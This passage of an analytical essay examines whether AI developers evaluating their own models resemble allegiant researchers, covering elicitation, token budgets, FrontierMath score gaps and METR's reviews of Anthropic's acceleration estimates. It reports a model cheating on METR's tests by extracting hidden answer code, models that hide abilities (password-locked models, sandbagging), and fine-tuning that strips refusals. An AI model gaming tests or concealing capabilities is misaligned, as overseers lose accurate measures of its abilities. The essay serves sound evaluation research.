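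Expertise cannot explain the 3-point lead. In their abstract for AAFS (2014), a forensic science conference, Murrie and Boccaccini say they assigned experts to sides at random. Experience, talent and prior attitudes should therefore have been about equal in the two groups, and everyone had taken the same workshop and read the same files, so the remaining systematic difference was the side they thought they were on. With about 52 experts on each side, chance might still leave the groups' average skill 0.2 standard deviations apart, but there is no reason to think that better scorers give higher scores.

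The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. It does suggest that expertise doesn't protect against allegiance, since the experts' experience and specialty did not explain the differences in their scores.

It also shows the effect of room for judgment more clearly than the comparison of nine tools does. With skill held constant, a preference influenced scores more on the tool that left more to judgment. This makes biased scoring a less likely explanation for the developers' advantage on actuarial tools, where evaluators have less freedom. Even with these tools, however, two evaluators can agree on a score and then compare it with different groups of past offenders. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of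 109 evaluators in which those who usually worked for the defence favoured ways of reporting scores that convey the lowest possible risk.

### From taking a side to believing in a test

The prosecution's expert has a reason to score an offender high, whereas a developer wants the scores to be right. Adding 3 points to everyone's score would not change the scores' correlation with reoffending. To inflate a tool's validity, a rater would have to give higher scores to the people who did reoffend, which requires some idea of who they were. This could happen when raters score old files after the outcomes are known. Blair and colleagues compared studies of that kind with studies that followed offenders forward in time and found no significant difference.

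The preference in the experiment was also new and weak. The experts had not chosen their side, and their attachment to it came mostly from a short talk with a lawyer who, according to RSOL Wisconsin, also hinted at future work. If such a preference can move scores by 3 points, a belief built up over a career might move them further. But it might also work differently, because someone whose reputation depends on a test may take more care over it, as Lilienfeld and Jones suggest, and may be more reluctant to see it fail.

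Long-held beliefs also affect who does the work. Neal asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would assess defendants who could face the death penalty. Eighteen would work for the defence but not for the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those 18 averaged 2.0 in their support for the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 3.3 among the 140 who would work for either side or the court. Random assignment removes this self-selection, so the experiment provides convincing evidence about the effect of being assigned a side but little about people who chose theirs.

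Developers chose their test, and they became expert in it over the same years they came to believe in it. Separating belief from skill would take the two-by-two design, which would cost far less with a test than with a therapy. Developers and equally well-trained outsiders could score the same old files without knowing who had reoffended, and a third party could then compare both sets of scores with the records.

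## Why AI developers may be best at testing their own models

Companies that build AI models usually test them, and so do some universities, nonprofits and government institutes. As with therapies and risk tools, the people who know a model best may get better results from it. Differences between teams can be easier to explain than in therapy research, because two teams can give the same tasks to copies of the same model. If their scores differ by more than chance, the difference must come from how they ran or scored the test.

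The models here are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from enormous amounts of text, and with suitable software they can also write and run computer programs. Developers don't build in each ability separately, so nobody has a complete list of what a model can do. Testers find out by giving it tasks, and the results depend on how they do this. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation.

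*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it performs well in the test at hand, and possesses it if it would perform well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

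A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, provided it didn't cheat or memorise the answers. But a model can have the ability and still fail because the testers gave up too soon on bringing it out, which is called under-elicitation. If developers are better at elicitation, they should get higher scores than outsiders from the same model.

### From a better prompt to further training

Elicitation usually starts with the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. Developers know which instructions and formats they used in training, while outsiders have to experiment. But developers can easily share this knowledge. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it a setup guide written for outside assessors.

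Testers can also give the model tools and a *scaffold*, which is software that lets it take an action, see the result and act again. A good scaffold takes engineers time to build, but it may raise a model's score considerably. OpenAI (2025) reported that its o3-mini model solved 39% of 477 software problems from SWE-bench Verified with an open-source scaffold and 61% with internal tools, which it described as "maximum capability elicitation". An outsider with only the open-source scaffold would have seen the model solve about 105 fewer problems.

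Testers can also let the model try more often or work for longer. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it will probably fail the first time but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 attempts. This matters most when someone can tell which attempt worked, as a hacker usually can.

Testers use tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, to measure how long it works. In hacking tests with the security company Irregular, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allow, and that the extra tokens led to the first solutions of some tasks. AISI later ran models with large token budgets on tests in several other fields, including mathematics and healthcare, and again warned about fixed budgets.

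A token limit affects the longest tasks most. According to The Decoder's account of that work, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks, it allowed 100 million tokens and reported that the model was still improving at that limit. By The Decoder's figures, a model would use up 100 million tokens long before it finished a week-long task.

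A developer with its own computing power can afford such tests more easily than a university. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI cautioned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. To test how well this works, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good example was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor examples recovered only part of the performance, no matter how many the researchers used.

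When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, they could often recover the ability by rewarding the model for those answers. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model is more capable than the people writing the examples. The models they tested were also small, and an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden may be easier to recover than one that testers have failed to find.

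Fine-tuning can need so few examples that the main obstacle for outsiders is access. They can fine-tune a model only if its developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or offers fine-tuning as a service. Outsiders with access may even have an advantage in a specialised field, because a virologist can write better examples of virology than most software engineers.

Finally, testers may need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Developers train models to refuse them, so a model that could carry out a cyberattack may score zero on a hacking test because it declined to try. If the weights are published, outsiders can remove the refusals themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a little fine-tuning undid safety training. If the weights aren't published, outsiders depend on the developer to provide such a version.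 OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning.

Even a skilled outsider can be misled by testing an unfinished version of a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because some published tests used an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that Anthropic released to selected partners in April was much stronger.

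### How far academic research lags

Academic papers show what can happen when testers lack these advantages. For *Frontier Lag*, an audit first posted in May, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that tested named language models on tasks in medicine, law, education and other fields. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when its researchers ran their test. For the comparison, they used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

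In the 12,668 papers with usable data, the median model was 10.45 points behind the best one available. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than its older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The median gap of 10.45 depends on a guess about when researchers tested the models. Fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text included a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83. In the 746 papers that included a date and had a usable score, it was 3.52. Much of the 10.45 may therefore reflect slow publication. The 3.52 is probably a better guide to how outdated the models were when tested, though researchers careful enough to give a date may also choose newer models.

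Even a modest delay matters when models improve quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, testing a model one year behind the best would understate the length of tasks the best could complete by a factor of about six.

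The audit provides less evidence about elicitation itself. Among papers with full text that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 21% reported whether the researchers had turned it on. Only 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools reported whether it had access to any. Researchers who didn't mention extended reasoning or tools may still have used them.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how much higher the scores would have been with better elicitation. In their illustration, the score on SWE-bench Verified drops from 80.8% to 9.9% after nine successive downgrades. But each of the three measured steps also switches to an older model, and the other six are estimates.

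The audit also has no comparison group of tests by developers, and many of the researchers probably wanted to know whether a familiar product was useful in their field, not the best performance they could get from it. The audit is good evidence that academics often test outdated models, but it provides little evidence about whether they would get lower scores than a developer from the *same* model.

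### Two scores for o3

A comparison requires a developer and an outsider who tested the same model. The best-known case involves FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them. Epoch AI's own result, published on 18 April 2025, was closer to 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

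Gülen (2025) reports that OpenAI's published results included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's, and that OpenAI's research chief had attributed the higher one to "aggressive test-time compute settings". The gap between OpenAI's higher score and Epoch AI's therefore seems to have come from the settings, and there is no sign that OpenAI's staff did better than Epoch AI's when they used more ordinary ones.

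Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's results may differ from Epoch's because OpenAI used more computing time, a more powerful internal scaffold, or different questions. OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch used 290.

A rough calculation shows that the different questions can't explain the whole gap, even under extreme assumptions, and they probably explain little of it. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the later set included all 180 of the earlier problems, and every correct answer was to one of those, o3 would have scored 16% on the earlier set. Epoch AI has also made ten problems public, which the 290 exclude. If all ten had been in OpenAI's set and o3 had solved every one, its score would have been 22%.

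The effect of tools is harder to assess, but there is some evidence from the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported that it solved more than 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when it could use Python. Epoch AI got 11%, according to a comment by its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer. Epoch AI's published method also lets models run Python, so access to Python alone doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI may have had a better scaffold.

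Computing time is the most likely main cause. OpenAI pointed to it for o3. Glazer, who read the reasoning from the high-scoring o3-mini run, described it as extremely long, with the model catching its own mistakes and backtracking until it found a solution. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold because models increasingly exceeded it, so its earlier tests may have cut some attempts short. Separating the effect of computing time from that of the scaffold would require running the same model with only one of them changed.

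The two teams may not have tested exactly the same model either. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model and used less computing power at every setting. Glazer thought there was "no publicly accessible way" to match the higher scores. An outsider could therefore have tested the public version correctly and still got lower scores.

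Training on FrontierMath questions can't easily explain why o3 scored lower in Epoch AI's test than in OpenAI's. It should have raised the score in both, unless the public version of o3 had missed the training. One might suspect such training because OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

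The scores are unreliable measures of mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The gap between the two testers' scores is still informative because both used versions from before the revision.

### Outsiders who did as well or better

Other tests suggest that developers' tools are not always better. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Critics had asked whether METR's general-purpose scaffolds understated the models' abilities, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put much work into their own coding products, Claude Code and Codex.

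METR (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex in February and found no significant advantage for either over its own scaffold. To allow for chance, it repeatedly resampled the results. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%, so if anything Codex was worse. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the time horizon.

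METR had also tried Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which, unlike GPT-5, was designed for it. The model's estimated time horizon was under an hour with Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes on METR's own scaffold. The tasks were not identical, though METR thought them reasonably comparable.

These results don't show that METR can match OpenAI's own testers. Programmers mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as they go, whereas METR's tests run without any human input. In some runs, GPT-5 finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. OpenAI got its 61% on SWE-bench Verified with internal tools, and METR's comparison didn't include any such tools. METR also acknowledges that its versions of the two products were "rough around the edges".

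METR also had help from the developer. For the test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this. The arrangement resembles a therapy's inventor training the therapists at a rival clinic. Equal results at the two clinics would show that the skill can be taught, but not that the rival clinic would have achieved them without that help.

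In one 2024 case, outsiders clearly did better than the first testers. Meta had published CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests on which language models did poorly. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, thought the models had too little opportunity to succeed. In a project called Naptime, the team gave the models several attempts, a debugger and other tools that human researchers use. The best score on tests of one common type of software flaw rose from 0.05 to 1.00.

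The Naptime tests included OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which neither Meta nor Google had built. Google's researchers had no inside knowledge of it, but they knew how people find flaws in software. In a test of hacking, that expertise can matter more than familiarity with the model. However, Naptime doesn't show whether OpenAI's own staff would have done even better, because they weren't among the testers.

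Scoring can matter even more than elicitation. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Two teams equally skilled at elicitation could therefore report very different results. METR considered none of the figures robust, and relied partly on scores that OpenAI had shared.

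### Where the developer's advantage is greatest

The paired results differ according to what the developer's side used:

| Model and test | With the developer's methods | With the outsider's methods |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath, high computing | Over 25% | About 10% |
| o3 on FrontierMath, OpenAI's lower score | About 10% | About 10% |
| o3-mini on FrontierMath | Over 32% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on METR's software tasks | Under 1 hour | 2 hours 42 minutes |

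OpenAI's methods produced much higher scores when it used computing power or internal tools that outsiders lacked. Its methods did no better when it used more ordinary settings or a product anyone could use. These comparisons suggest that developers' advantage comes mainly from resources and access, and less from skill, but four comparisons of one company's models can't establish a general rule.

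Developers' advantage should be greatest on long tasks where the model can check its own work, such as finding a flaw in a program and testing an attack on it. Extra computing time helps most on these tasks, according to The Decoder. It helped little on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, because every model stopped improving within the standard budget. On short questions of that kind, a competent outsider with the current model should come close to the developer's score.

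Publishing a model's weights also reduces the developer's advantage, because outsiders can then fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, though they still need enough computing power and good training examples. If the test requires specialist knowledge, outsiders who know the subject may even do better than a developer who knows only the model.

A low score from an outsider is sometimes correct, because elicitation cannot bring out an ability that a model lacks. The essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes models going in circles on competition problems for ninth-graders. It guesses that OpenAI's methods would not have made much difference.

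The expertise explanation therefore applies to AI developers, though differently than to therapists. A therapist may need years to learn a method well, and the inventor can't simply hand over the skill. A developer can give outsiders much of its advantage by supplying the right version of the model, a guide to its tools and a large token budget. If outsiders get lower scores because they lack these things, that is partly the developer's decision. Developers also don't always use their full advantage. OpenAI had good reason to push o3 hard on FrontierMath, where a high score was good publicity, but a developer may have reasons to stop early when testing for a dangerous ability.

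## Why a developer may find too little danger

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses these tests. The company chooses tasks that represent the dangerous ability and decides what score would mean that misuse is possible. Its staff then try to get the model to score highly. If they can't, the company would typically argue that the model lacks the ability, so "no mitigations are required".

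A low score can save a developer money and time. Shah and colleagues list measures a dangerous model may need, including training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users, restricting it to vetted customers and protecting its weights from theft. Restricting a model reduces sales, and each of these measures can delay a release while competitors catch up.

### Skill and preference pull in opposite directions

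In a therapy trial, a proponent's skill improves her therapy's results, and any bias she has makes them look even better. In a test for dangerous capabilities, skilled testers raise the score by getting more out of the model, but bias from wanting to release the model without costly safeguards lowers it.

| Kind of test | Effect of the proponent's skill | Effect of the proponent's preference |
|---|---|---|
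| Therapy trial | Better result for the favoured therapy | Better result for the favoured therapy |
| Mathematics test of a developer's own model | Higher score | Higher score |
| Dangerous capability test of a developer's own model | Higher score | Lower score, if the developer wants to avoid safeguards |

If a developer reports a higher danger score than outsiders do, a wish for a low score can't be the reason. But the developer's score might have been higher still if it had wanted a high one. If its greater skill and access raise its score by 15 points and half-hearted testing lowers it by 15, its score will match an outsider's, although both effects are large. In psychotherapy, people saw a possible problem because allegiance was associated with results, but here there might be no association to notice.

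Developers also have reasons to want a high score. A model that is good at finding software flaws impresses customers and investors, and a company that calls its model too dangerous for general release is also advertising how powerful it is. Developers also benefit from a reputation for candour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of Anthropic's periodic reports on its models' dangers, but now credits the company with revealing "a lot of new information, some of it rather alarming". A developer that found no danger would look careless, or worse, if criminals then used its model in an attack.

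It is harder to say what a developer wants than what a therapy's inventor wants. The same company could want a high score for its hacking product one month and a low score before a rushed release the next.

### When to stop testing

Even a tester with no preference has to decide when to stop. A therapy trial ends when the researchers have treated and assessed the planned number of patients. Elicitation has no such end point, because a tester can always try another prompt, more computing power or more training examples. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear point at which elicitation is enough.

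Suppose a model needs 50 points on a set of hacking tasks to count as dangerous. A team's best score is 30 after one week of work, and would be 45 after two weeks and 52 after three. If the team stops after two weeks, it will report 45 and the company will release the model without extra safeguards. This can happen even if nobody foresaw that another week would raise the score to 52. The team may have stopped because it had a launch date to meet or ran out of ideas.

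A preference can also affect which results the team rechecks, as Lilienfeld and Jones noted about psychological tests. A developer alarmed by a score of 52 will probably look for leaked answers and cheating, and may rightly lower the score by a few points. One who is pleased with a score of 45 has less reason to look for a broken tool or tasks the model refused to attempt.

How much testing is enough also depends on who might misuse the model. Shah and colleagues call it naive to infer that nobody can cause harm with a model solely from the failure of Google DeepMind's staff to do so, partly because a bad actor "may put in much more effort than we do". Two weeks of testing can't reveal everything that a criminal group or a government might achieve in a year. If the developer publishes the model's weights, attackers can also keep trying with methods invented after the tests.

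### How two low scores can agree and both be wrong

As a formula:

measured score = reachable capability − shortfall

Reachable capability is the score that a determined and well-equipped user could get from the model. The shortfall is how far the testers' score falls below it, and it shrinks as their skill, access and effort increase. A lack of any one of these can limit how much the others help. For example, a highly skilled outsider will still fall well short if the model refuses every request, as will a developer with skill and full access who spends only an afternoon on the test.

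Suppose the threshold for safeguards is 50 and the model's reachable capability is 60, so the model needs safeguards. The developer could have scored 58 but stops early and gets 45. An outside team works hard but gets only 40 because it has poor tools and a small budget. Both teams conclude that the model is below the threshold.

The independent team's similar result does not confirm the developer's, because both teams would have reported a score below 50 even though the model was dangerous. The developer fell short because it made too little effort, and the independent team because it lacked access.

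It is better to rely on the highest valid score than to average the two. Averaging usually helps because errors partly cancel out, but shortfalls can't cancel out because every one of them makes the score too low. The average of 45 and 40 is 42.5, which is further from the truth than the developer's own 45.

The score has to be valid. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of five equally good attempts will be about 6 points too high on average. A model can also cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

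A valid high score shows that the model has the ability, even if the tester was a novice, a competitor or a critic who wanted the model to look dangerous. The meaning of a low score depends on how far the tester fell short of what the model can do. A score of 45 rules out a reachable capability of 50 only if that shortfall was less than 5 points, but a score of 15 would rule it out even if the shortfall was 30.

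A developer's effort is hard to observe directly, but outsiders can sometimes reveal a lack of it. If a team with less access scores higher than the developer, access can't explain the developer's low score. The likeliest explanation is that the developer didn't try hard enough:

| Developer's score | Score of an outsider with less access | Likeliest interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40 | The model may or may not be dangerous, because both teams may have fallen short |
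| 57 | 40 | The model is dangerous, and the outsider lacked skill or access |
| 45 | 52 | The model is dangerous, and the developer made too little effort |

The last interpretation can be wrong. The outsiders may know more about the subject, or the two teams may have scored the same answers differently. A gap of 7 points could also be partly due to chance.

A developer can put too little effort into a test, and score far too low as a result, without wanting a low score. The hacking tests on which Google's Project Zero did much better than Meta included a model from OpenAI, and Meta had no obvious reason to make a competitor's model look harmless.

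The shortfall would also grow if a model deliberately hid an ability, though according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing so.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

In 2026, Anthropic and METR disagreed over how to describe how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can check them.

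Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this danger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold has two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the increase, rather than something like more computing power. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

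Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic also said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

METR read a private version in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

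In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

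METR's criticism seems fair. A figure of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, but the uncertainty in such estimates is many times larger than the gap of 0.03. Readers of the public version would have learned that Anthropic thought it was below the threshold, but not that its estimate was so close to it.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

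Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| Estimate from the index | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
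| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The shortfall formula only partly fits this case. METR based its estimates on Anthropic's own data. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it did not get more out of a model than Anthropic had. Nothing here suggests that Anthropic made too little effort to measure the acceleration. Anthropic had privately reached almost the same figure as METR, but it understated the acceleration to the public.

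Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the difference, since the same company wrote both versions from the same data. A wish to appear below the threshold would explain it, but so would the loss of detail in a shorter account or a reluctance to publish figures that competitors could use. Anthropic may also have given weight to its view that the estimate was too high.

The threshold also leaves room for judgment. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress had doubled, AI would then have raised the rate from 1.0 to about 1.8, and other factors would have added the rest. This would cross the threshold if AI has to account for only most of the doubling, but not if it has to account for all of it. METR also noted that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. The policy refers to the *fastest*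 sustained rate, so a different baseline could lower the multiple.

Anthropic can also change the threshold, as it had done since its previous risk report. Mowshowitz thought the new wording on AI research was harder to follow but fine. Mowshowitz expects developers to modify a threshold, or find another way to ignore the crossing, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. In the worked example, moving the threshold from 50 to 65 would free the developer from safeguards even if it had tested the model perfectly. Mowshowitz also expects that a developer would treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hadn't.

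Outsiders without METR's access had even less chance of spotting the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that anyone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Data from unreleased models made that argument hard to defend. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the study of password-locked models, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

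Before November, Greenblatt, a well-informed outsider, and Anthropic, the developer, had both publicly put the acceleration below two. This resembles the agreement between the scores of 45 and 40. Greenblatt had not seen the internal data, and Anthropic had not told the public how close to two its estimate was, so their agreement was not evidence that the threshold was far away.

### What Anthropic's response reveals

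Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland wrote to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions (White, 2026). Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, had already said that many of those conclusions matched his own.

They also defended Anthropic's decision to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. White wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and that the company would not give the committee an unredacted copy. White accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

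The redactions removed evidence that readers would need to rule out the estimate of 1.4, which would put Anthropic well below its threshold, so readers have to trust METR that the acceleration is nearer two. But the redactions are poor evidence that Anthropic wanted the danger to look small, because they left METR's main conclusion in place and a wish to protect commercial secrets explains them at least as well.

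METR's earlier reviews give some idea of whether the August report was unusual. In March, METR broadly agreed with Anthropic about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, but had reservations about some of the supporting claims (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, but did not think the report adequately supported it. METR maintained both judgments in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

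Some of the flaws METR found in February's evidence could have made the danger look either larger or smaller. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, a flaw that could only make the danger look smaller. Six months later, METR reported something close to that possibility.

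The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic is weaker support when their evidence comes from the company. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, but that left little time to check Anthropic's scores. If those scores had understated the model's abilities, METR's assessment would probably have understated them too.

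### Developers that applied safeguards without proof of danger

In some prominent cases, developers treated an unclear result as a sign of danger, which one would not expect if they mainly wanted to avoid safeguards.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could not clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. Two months later, in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI said it was treating ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

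When testers may have underestimated a model's ability by an unknown amount, it is sensible to add a margin to its score. If a model scores 45 and the testers may have missed 10 points, a cautious developer will act as if it had scored 55.

These decisions count against the view that developers always reach the most convenient conclusion, but they are weaker evidence about how often developers find too little danger. Both companies had been preparing the safeguards in advance, so applying them was easier than starting from scratch. Announcing them also made the companies look responsible and their models powerful. A developer that takes precautions usually says so, while one that stops testing too early just reports a low score, so the public will hear about most cautious decisions and few careless ones.

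Anthropic's acceleration threshold later became another precautionary case. According to Cotra, the company said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An amended filing on 10 November said that Anthropic had met it, based on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. This was more cautious than waiting for proof, but METR had published its findings five days earlier, and investors may sue a company that understates risks in such a filing. Anthropic might not have made the same statement without those pressures.

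Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as it could make them in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). These versions still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with models whose weights were already public, they might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but they did not substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

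In this study, OpenAI's staff worked to raise a score that their employer had reason to want low. Lack of effort therefore probably lowered the score less than it would in a test that only asks the finished model to do the tasks. It may still have lowered the score somewhat, since outsiders with the weights can keep working on them for years. The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI's rating of o3. If OpenAI's tests had failed to bring out o3's full abilities, a model weaker than o3 could still be more dangerous than that rating implied.

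The study's result was also convenient for OpenAI, which found little additional danger and released the model, as it presumably wanted to. One would expect this if the model was relatively harmless, so it doesn't count against the study. But the result doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the score had been high.

### Opportunity without proof of motive

Developers often benefit from a low danger score, which gives them a possible motive to find too little danger. They also have the opportunity, because they decide when to stop testing, how to describe the result and sometimes where to set the threshold. To prove that the motive affected the result, someone would have to show that it changed a developer's choices. Murrie's team could show this for forensic experts because it randomly assigned them to the prosecution or the defence, but none of the cases here provides a comparable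 test.

The difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report comes closest to such evidence, because the company had the same skill and data for both. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This episode is even less clear, because the decision alone can't show whether the company feared an embarrassing answer or found the work too costly or sensitive.

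METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. The need for access and the prospect of a job would tend to make METR gentler on Anthropic, so its criticisms of the company are somewhat more convincing than its agreement.

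When someone is deciding whether a model is safe to release, the developer's reason for finding too little danger makes little difference to how much they can trust a low score. A score that is 15 points too low is just as dangerous whether the developer had a tight deadline or didn't want to know the true result. But the reason does affect the remedy, because a developer that lacks computing power or specialist knowledge would find more with additional resources, while one that prefers a low score might not use them.

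A pattern across many tests would be better evidence of motive than any single case. Suppose a developer regularly put as much effort into testing its models' mathematics as OpenAI put into testing o3 on FrontierMath, but much less into testing their hacking, even though it knew that extra computing time improved results on both. Lack of skill could not explain the difference, though a limited budget might.

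## Test designs that keep the skill and check the preference

People who have to act on a test result can seldom find out which result the testers wanted, but they can choose a design that gives those hopes less influence. The simplest option is to exclude proponents, though this can replace an error in a therapy's favour with an error against it. The remaining testers may know the method poorly or dislike it, as happened in many trials of humanistic therapies. Schünemann and colleagues note that other reviews also found that researchers leaned against these therapies and tested weak versions of them.

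### Designs from psychotherapy

A trial can instead give each treatment its own experts. The trial protocol *Comparing systemic therapy and cognitive behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorders* describes this design for two centres. Each therapy has its own trainers, supervisors and therapists, who are "equally allegiant to their method". Both teams follow equally detailed manuals, get the same support and contribute the same number of hours.

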